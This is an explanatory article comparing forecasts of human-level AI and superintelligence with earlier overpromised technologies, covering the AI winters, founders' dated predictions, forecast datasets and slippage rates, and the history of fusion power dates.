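# AI forecasts compared with earlier overpromised technologies: AI winters, fusion power and crewed Mars missions

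## What exactly is being compared?

People who doubt that very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is near often point to earlier technologies whose promoters named dates and missed them. The usual examples are AI itself, since some of its founders expected thinking machines within a few decades; fusion power, which would make electricity from the energy released when light atomic nuclei merge; and crewed flight to Mars. The forecasts now in dispute are mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. How much the comparison proves depends on which old forecasts are included and how badly each one failed.

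As of December 2026, large investments depend on the answer. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes the AI company xAI) will make up to $828 billion of capital investments this year, largely in data centres and chips. For the first four companies, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives a figure above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. AI has also produced results that few people expected so soon. In September the AI company OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic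 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. People still disagree about what this progress implies. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts that AI is improving fast but doubts that change will be as quick or as large as the believers expect.

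### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a person. Forecasters use different tests for AGI, though, and the same machine could pass some and fail others. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. In 1997, Gubrud required systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that journalists described in December 2024, OpenAI would have reached AGI only once it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very good narrow product might pass this profit test but fail Gubrud's.

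"Human level" is also loosely defined. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that people differ widely from one another and that nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine the scores, or what resources each side may use. This is a serious problem for a mathematical theory of AGI, but it matters less for judging old forecasts, because we can tell that a machine promised for 1978 did not arrive that year without an exact threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 2025 scheme, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), instead grades generality on five levels, and only a system at the top level can do every human cognitive task in every domain. Either way, a date for AGI means little until the forecaster has said what the machine must be able to do by then.

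Superintelligence is a stronger claim than AGI. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the field, warns against reading AGI as all-knowing and all-powerful, and reserves the term "artificial super-intelligence" for that. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This history comes from Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

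An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after the field has disappointed expectations. AI researchers introduced the term at a panel discussion in 1984, near the peak of a boom. The moderator, Drew McDermott, feared that inflated expectations would "eventually result in disaster". Researchers can miss a forecast date without losing their funding, and a loss of funding can also affect those who never promised a thinking machine.

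A forecast horizon is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it names, so a forecast made in 2026 about 2036 has a horizon of ten years. A reference class is a group of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that group. If 10 of 40 past railway projects opened on time, the base rate is 25%, which is a sensible first guess for the next railway. But the next railway may also be a tunnelling project, or the work of a firm that always finishes early, and each of those classes has its own base rate. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution.

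### The argument, step by step

Muehlhauser describes meeting the view that AI has gone through repeated over-hype, and that today's projections are therefore likely to be too optimistic as well. Stated so that it covers any technology, the argument runs:

1. Experts promised some result by a certain date.
2. The date passed without the result.
3. A new promise resembles the old ones.
4. So people should believe the new promise less than its makers ask them to.

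Comparing AI forecasts with earlier overpromised technologies is ordinary base-rate reasoning, which is a legitimate form of argument. It can show that the new promise is less likely to come true than it sounds, but not that it is false. People can still misuse it by choosing the wrong cases, overstating how closely AI resembles them, or discounting the new promise by too much or too little.

A list of past technology forecasts compiled from memory overrepresents failures, because technologies that arrived on time leave few embarrassing quotations behind. A systematic search can be lopsided too. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that 46 came from three sources: five from the field's earliest scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Early researchers who expected slow progress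 may also have had less reason to publish a date.

Some of the best-known examples of AI overpromising are doubtful. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The boom of the early 1980s was, in Muehlhauser's judgment, mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser still finds that several of the field's founders expected something like human-level AI within a couple of decades. Selecting different examples can just as easily favor the optimists. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and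 Dan Williams points out that this happened. A reference class of forecasts like that one would suggest adjusting predictions toward faster progress.

The resemblance needs checking separately, because two promises can sound alike even when the technologies have little in common. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025), a longtime proponent of fusion energy, finds the talk around superintelligence familiar, with its promises that a revolution is at hand and utopia is one round of investment away. This similarity in sales pitches is some reason for doubt, since people who need money have a motive to name early dates in any field. But whether a date holds also depends on how many engineering problems remain unsolved and how quickly and cheaply people can try out solutions, which can't be judged from the pitch. Language models improved quickly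 enough that Donovan's description of them as "bad at math" was out of date within a year.

Donovan also sees a difference: engineers can say what a working fusion plant would have to do, while nobody has a clear way to measure superintelligence. This makes superintelligence forecasts harder to score. A company can declare success early by picking an easy test, and critics can refuse to concede any success, since people have tended to stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it, as they did with chess.

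Even if the cases are fair and the resemblance is real, the comparison supports only lowering the forecast, without showing by how much. Someone who starts at a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2035 could drop to 50% or to 5%, and either would be consistent with the argument. For a government deciding whether to prepare, 60% and 50% are practically the same, but 5% is very different. It also matters whether the discount pushes the expected date back by, say, fifteen years or reduces the chance that the technology ever works. Dan Williams, though broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

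### Four outcomes that "overpromised" runs together

A promise can fail because the promised technology never arrives, but observation alone can't establish this. For example, no one has landed on Mars as of December 2026, but that doesn't show that no one ever will. We could conclude that only if someone proved a landing impossible or everyone gave up on it.

A predicted technology can also arrive late. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after his deadline. Anyone who concluded in 1970 that machines would never play championship chess was also wrong.

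Sometimes a technology arrives in a weaker form than was promised. The founders of AI hoped for machines that could reason about anything, but by the 1980s the field was selling expert systems. One of these could only configure computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, though by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes.

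Sometimes a technology works as described but isn't worth its cost. The supersonic airliner Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, and only two airlines ever bought it. AI could in principle go the same way, if models do everything forecasters said they would but companies never earn back what they spent on data centres. Investors would call that a failure, but it wouldn't reassure people who worry about what very capable AI might do.

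Marking all four as "failed" hides the differences between them, which readers most need to know. If superintelligence is forecast for 2030 and arrives in 2040, the forecasters will have been wrong about the date but right about nearly everything that mattered, and governments will have had ten extra years to prepare. If excellent narrow tools arrive instead, most of the preparation will have been for a different technology.

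### Measuring how far a date moves

For promises still outstanding, the slippage rate puts a number on the delay. It is the number of years by which the forecast date has moved, divided by the number of years between the two forecasts:

slippage rate = (second date − first date) ÷ (year of second forecast − year of first forecast)

Here is an invented example. In 2000 a panel of shipbuilders expects the first cargo ship without a crew to cross the Atlantic in 2020. In 2010 the same panel expects it in 2025. Ten years have gone by and the date has moved by five, so the slippage rate is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. Had the panel given other answers in 2010, the rate would have come out like this:

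| Date named in 2010 | Slippage rate | Years still to wait in 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | −0.2 | 8 |
| 2020 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 2030 | 1 | 20 |
| 2035 | 1.5 | 25 |

A rate of 0 means the project is on schedule. At 1, the ship is always twenty years away, as in the old joke about fusion, and above 1 the wait gets longer. Below 0, the forecast date moves earlier. Values between 0 and 1 cause the arguments. At 0.5, after ten years, a critic can truthfully say that the date keeps slipping, and the panel can truthfully reply that the wait has shrunk from twenty years to fifteen.

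If the slippage rate stays constant and below 1, the full wait equals the first forecast horizon divided by (1 − rate). For the shipbuilders that is 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 years, so the ship sails in 2040. At a rate of 0.8, the wait would be 100 years. But a single breakthrough or funding cut can change the rate.

The calculation is meaningful only if both forecasts concern the same event and come from comparable people. Two of Good's forecasts nearly qualify. In 1962 Good guessed 1978 as the date for machines that would improve on their own design and set off an explosion in science. By 1970 the guess for an ultraintelligent machine was "c. 1994 ± 10". The date moved 16 years in 8, a slippage rate of 2. Both forecasts come from the same person and concern roughly the same event, but the ten-year margin in the second would allow any rate from 0.75 to 3.25.

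Most pairs of forecasts are harder to compare. If the first date comes from a founder raising money and the second from a survey of academics, the gap between them reflects the change of speaker as well as any delay. A trend line through Muehlhauser's 65 forecasts would have this problem because it would start with AI's founders, continue with futurists and end with interviewees. AGI will also seem to come closer if the later forecaster has simply defined it by an easier test. An average over technologies that people are still waiting for leaves out those that have arrived, so it will tend to make forecasters look worse than they were.

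## What did AI researchers promise before 2000, and what came of it?

Several of AI's founders published dated forecasts, and most of the dates passed without the promised machine being built. These founders were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. Their forecasts explain less about the AI winters than people usually assume, because the clearest winter followed a boom in which hardly anyone predicted human-level AI.

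### The forecasts in their original wording

The most quoted forecasts come from a speech that Herbert Simon wrote with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon gave it in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production schedules. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Computers would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about the characteristics of programs.

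Simon admitted that the evidence for this was thin. In an extract in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he warned that successful programs of the right kind were "still very few". He cited a program that had learned to tell an O from an A, one by him and Newell that proved theorems, a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair game of checkers, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. From these examples he concluded that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. This last claim is the closest to AGI, and Simon gave no date for it.

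IBM's computer Deep Blue fulfilled the chess forecast by beating Garry Kasparov on May 11, 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*). A few months later, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) reviewed all four forecasts. Sullivan's best match for the theorem forecast was a 1996 proof by software at Argonne National Laboratory. It settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question that had been open for about sixty years, but the software hadn't discovered the theorem it proved. Sullivan could think of no match for the music forecast, and found the psychology forecast hard to assess because the field is so diverse.

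*citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) is an email exchange about the speech. Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again, adding, "Some people never seem to learn." He had a case, since computers did eventually win at chess and prove theorems that mathematicians cared about. But he had predicted each result "within ten years," and chess took four times that long.

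Simon also famously predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates the prediction to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980, though people often date it to 1965. In context, Simon was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do. He expected people to keep the jobs at which they were relatively better, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI.

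That reading seems too kind, because Simon put no such limit on what would be technically possible. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023), also quotes a 1960 statement in which Simon expected researchers to duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities "within the next decade". Simon was badly wrong about that timing, but roughly right about which work people would still be doing in the meantime. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reviewed a 1960 essay in which Simon described how people and machines would divide up the work of a corporation in 1985, and judged that its predictions "hold up remarkably well".

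I. J. Good, whose forecast slipped quickly from 1978 to "c. 1994", had started in 1959 with an estimate of 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" for a really useful artificial brain, or between 1972 and 1989. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. His miss counts for less than one by Simon because he gave odds, and a person who gives something a 60% chance should expect to be wrong four times in ten. Good also expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which has held up better than his date, since today's leading AI models are neural networks.

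Marvin Minsky was vaguer about timing. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

The much shorter forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970, of three to eight years, deserves little weight. Besides Minsky's denial, Muehlhauser lists plain errors in the article. Its author, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and wrote that it could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotes were "imaginary or completely out of context". Minsky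 later recalled having agreed with another founder, John McCarthy, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, after the eight years had passed, so it remains uncertain what he expected in 1970.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
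| Simon and Newell, 1957 (printed 1958) | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997, though not in an official title match |
| Same speech | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Closest match by 1997: software solved the Robbins problem in 1996, but a person had posed it |
| Same speech | A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No clear match even by 1997 |
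| Same speech | Most psychological theories are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Hard to score; computer models became influential |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 (often dated 1965) | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
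| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1992 to 1997 | Missed |
| Minsky as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | A machine with an average person's general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen; Minsky denied the quotation |

### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser also read or skimmed several histories of AI and tried to work out what a sensible observer would have believed at the time. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Even in those years, the vast majority of AI publications gave no timetable. After about 1973, few experts talked of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had seen the early forecasts fail.

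The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought comes from a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore thought human-level AI was more than 20 years off, but the 27% who expected it sooner show that the optimism went beyond a few famous names. The survey came at the end of the hype, and nobody seems to have run one in 1960, when the answers might have been bolder.

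Some well-placed people were sceptical at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. In 1961 he told a panel that problems such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer. At the same panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read print faster than a person if properly programmed. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

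The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early criticism in a 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Histories of AI disagree about its quality. Muehlhauser expected to agree with those that dismiss it, because he doubted that a philosopher with a dissertation on Heidegger would have much to offer on AI. After reading it, he judged the criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He guesses that if he had studied AI in that period for under 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have been swept up in the excitement. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

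Muehlhauser admits that he can't set aside his knowledge of how the next fifty years went, so these guesses are limited evidence. But if he is right, a careful outsider in the 1960s could have spotted the overoptimism by looking at what the programs did and how they worked, without a record of earlier failed forecasts, which didn't yet exist.

### The cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

American AI research depended heavily on one sponsor, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which by one account spent more on AI than everyone else combined. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford received the largest share. Haigh describes a system with no formal competition for grants and no promised deliverables. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had been on the MIT faculty, came to ARPA from a military contractor and later returned to MIT.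 AI researchers also needed expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell, so they had no other source of funding if a sponsor withdrew its support.

The first setback was in machine translation. Military agencies had paid for early research on it, and in 1966 ALPAC, a panel of scientists backed by the CIA, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation, reviewed the results. The panel found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. In this small, simple example of an AI winter, researchers promised a specific product, failed to deliver it and lost their funding.

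In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to Haigh, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he opposed the ambition to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. The government used the report as its basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities.

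In the United States, Congress worried that the military had gained too much power over university research during the Vietnam War. In 1973 it barred ARPA from funding work that wasn't directly related to military needs. The agency became DARPA, with the D for "Defense", and began to require a military justification for its grants. Disappointment with AI may have made some of these decisions easier. But Congress was restricting research of every kind, so AI laboratories would have been affected even if Simon's forecasts had been on schedule.

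Haigh argues that there was no first AI winter, although many histories group these events into one lasting from about 1974 to 1980. Membership grew quickly in SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The main international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also rose steadily through the decade.

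Haigh argues that the usual story reflects who told it. The laboratories that had depended on ARPA's informal funding deals were hurt most by any cut, and their graduates were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never received such money.

These figures measure interest in AI, not spending on it, and joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. Haigh acknowledges that the leading sites may have suffered. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, accepts that the cuts hurt basic research, but he calls the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. If an AI winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, the United States did not have one in the 1970s. The case is stronger for Britain, where the government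 withdrew support for AI research from most universities.

### Expert systems and the collapse of the late 1980s

By the late 1970s many researchers had concluded that intelligence depends more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Expert systems put this idea to commercial use. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM, explains how they were built. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's decisions as rules, and loaded the rules into a program that could chain them together. The engineer then ran test cases, traced each mistake to the chain of rules that had produced it, and went back to the specialist for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's main promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgment.

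The ordering system that saved the Digital Equipment Corporation some $40 million a year had 480 rules in its first version. Results like that attracted money, and a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes describes an industry growing from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Its customers wanted software that could diagnose an infection or configure a computer, and they didn't need it to think like a person.

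Governments aimed higher. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as a major economic threat to the United States, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which restored the funding cut after Lighthill's report. An American industrial consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, backed Cyc, a project to give a computer everyday common sense. Cyc's leader, Doug Lenat, estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, and that the machine could then learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million.

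DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The agency sold it to Congress by promising direct military applications, and chose self-driving vehicles as a test case. The plan rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were good enough, and would work on a large scale once computers became faster.

Some AI researchers saw trouble coming. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computing had become cheap. That year Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion called "The Dark Ages of AI", which gave the AI winter its name. The phrase alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. In McDermott's worst case for the next five years, Strategic Computing "collapses miserably"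 because its vehicles won't drive, the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, and Japan's government gets out of computing. Every start-up fails, big companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott wanted his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent this outcome.

Most of the scenario came about, though Haigh slightly overstates it in writing that by the end of the decade it was happening "just as described". Speech recognition under Strategic Computing made good progress, for instance, and AI funding in South Korea was rising. But DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards fast numerical calculation. Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to the retreat. Ten years after Japan's announcement, nobody had built the intelligent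 computers it described. Cyc outlived its sponsor and has grown to 30 million rules, but Lenat's hope that it would go on to teach itself did not come true.

The expert systems business failed because its product cost too much to run. Companies that bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain its rules. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other firms could afford that, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as bold, unproven ideas. Company and university laboratories built the prototypes, with the crucial work done at IBM and Berkeley, and start-ups with university ties began selling the technology at around the same time as expert systems. Relational databases became standard in almost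 every large company. Both technologies were fashionable in 1984, so popularity alone couldn't have shown which would last.

The slump lasted about two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Research on neural networks, which led to today's AI, continued mostly under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

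The published forecasts fit Muehlhauser's view that this boom was not about human-level AI. He found only three forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's, and none had much to do with expert systems. Most forecasts of thinking machines came before 1973, and no general collapse of interest followed them. The worst collapse came about fifteen years later, after companies and governments had invested in less ambitious systems.

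### Is human-level AI always 15 to 25 years away?

A few famous quotations can't show whether forecasters as a group kept moving the date, so *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a larger collection. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of these gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and using the date unchanged if it was only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI.

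This procedure needed a lot of judgment. Forecasts of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up fifty years apart in the data, though the two speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala tested an old suspicion that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. A date at that distance is near enough to make a researcher's work sound relevant, but far enough away that nobody will prove the researcher wrong during their current career. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 others. The cluster is real, but about two-thirds of the forecasts lay outside it, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure "weak evidence".

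They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 forecasts put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts forecast no differently from non-experts and that current forecasts look just like the ones that had already failed. People still repeat both conclusions, but both have serious problems.

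The finding about experts rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. The authors had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecast was reached, and counted everything marked "expert authority" as the work of an expert. An AI researcher who gave actual reasons for a date could therefore land among the non-experts. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong supplied new figures that sorted the forecasters by occupation:

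| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People who worked on AGI named a date 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers did, though the numbers in each group are small. Some of this difference may be self-selection, since a person who thinks AGI is centuries off has little reason to spend a career on it.

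*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, the forecasting project that published Grace's correction, describes a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed forecasts. In an example similar to the paper's, three people make predictions in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one expecting AI within ten years, one within twenty and one within thirty. If AI hasn't arrived by 2011, six of the nine forecasts have failed: three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, although only a third of all the forecasts were. Short forecasts fail sooner, so a set of failed forecasts will normally contain a larger share of them than the full set. If the two sets look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then later forecasters must have been behaving differently from earlier ones, so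 the match can't show that recent forecasts share the old faults.

AI Impacts then compared early and late forecasts directly. It first removed duplicates, survey results and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some missing forecasts. This left the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined. Forecasts made before and after 2000 gave similar waits for AI. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic. All six gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen about 1.6% of the time if each were equally likely to fall above or below the median.

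But the median answer in the 1972 survey was fifty years, a longer wait than in most of the ten surveys since 2005, which commonly gave medians of twenty to forty. The 1972 median is rough because respondents apparently had no option between twenty and fifty years, but they still don't look more optimistic than later researchers.

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar kinds of people, probably because people with exciting expectations are more likely to announce them. The best-remembered early forecasts therefore probably make the field look more reckless than it was, and the same caution applies to public statements from any later period.

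If forecasters in different decades all say human-level AI is twenty years away, the predicted date slips by a year every year. AI Impacts points out that a sensible forecaster could produce this pattern, not only one who is guessing. Suppose you think there is a 3.4% chance of human-level AI arriving in any given year. Your median wait is then about twenty years. If a decade passes without it and you still believe in the same yearly chance, your median wait is still about twenty years. This can be perfectly reasonable, but it means you learned nothing from a decade of AI research that would change the yearly chance, and your forecast gives other people very little information about whether AI is getting closer.

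## Why is fusion power still not on the grid?

No fusion plant had sold electricity by December 2026, about seventy years after physicists began predicting when fusion power would arrive. Governments spent much less on fusion than their own planners asked for, which explains part of the delay. The physics was also harder than early forecasters assumed, and some of the engineering problems of a working plant remain unsolved.

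Most fusion reactor designs merge the nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so engineers have to heat the fuel to about 100 million degrees before enough nuclei collide hard enough to merge. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container can hold. Most machines confine it with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped device called a tokamak. Others use lasers to crush a small pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart.

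Physicists use Q for the ratio of the energy a fusion reaction releases to the energy the fuel receives. Scientific breakeven is a Q of 1, but a power plant needs a much higher Q. Suppose a heating system uses 200 megawatts of electricity to deliver 100 megawatts to the plasma. At a Q of 1, fusion adds another 100 megawatts, and a turbine that turns 40% of the combined heat into electricity produces 80 megawatts, less than half of what the heating system uses. At a Q of 10, the turbine produces 440 megawatts, which leaves 240 megawatts to run the magnets and pumps and supply customers. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for members of Congress, Rowberg (2000) writes that an operating reactor requires a Q above 10.

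The National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California that the US government built mainly to study nuclear weapons, first passed breakeven in December 2022. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the reaction released 3.15, a Q of about 1.5. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid (EnergyNow, 2023), so the reaction returned about 1% of that energy, and only as heat. Later shots have released up to 8.6 megajoules, or about 3%. A power plant would also have to fire more than once a second, and Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, write that lasers able to do this at such energies remain out of reach.

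No magnetic fusion machine has reached breakeven. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England holds the record, a Q of 0.63 set in 1997.

### The early dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that within two decades someone would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way. Three years later, British scientists announced that ZETA, a machine at Harwell, had probably achieved this, because they had detected neutrons, which fusion gives off. They withdrew the claim within months because the neutrons came from a small number of nuclei accelerated by instabilities, not from the heat of the plasma as a whole. They had misread an experiment rather than predicted too early a date, but their mistake showed how poorly anyone understood hot plasma at the time.

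In 1968 David Rose, a fusion researcher at MIT, thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that (Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*). On that schedule, the first electricity would have come between 1993 and 2003.

American officials also had to give Congress dates when they asked for money, and Rowberg went through the committee reports to collect them:

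| Year stated | What officials or Congress expected | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1967 | Proof that controlled fusion is feasible | 1977 to 1978 |
| 1971 | The same, with adequate funding | 1980 |
| 1974 | A demonstration power reactor, earlier expected in the mid-1990s | Late 1990s |
| 1976 | A demonstration power reactor | 2005 to 2010 |
| 1980 | A demonstration reactor, as a target in law | 2000 |
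| 1984 | Practical fusion power | 2024 to 2034 |
| 1990 | Commercial fusion power | 2025 |

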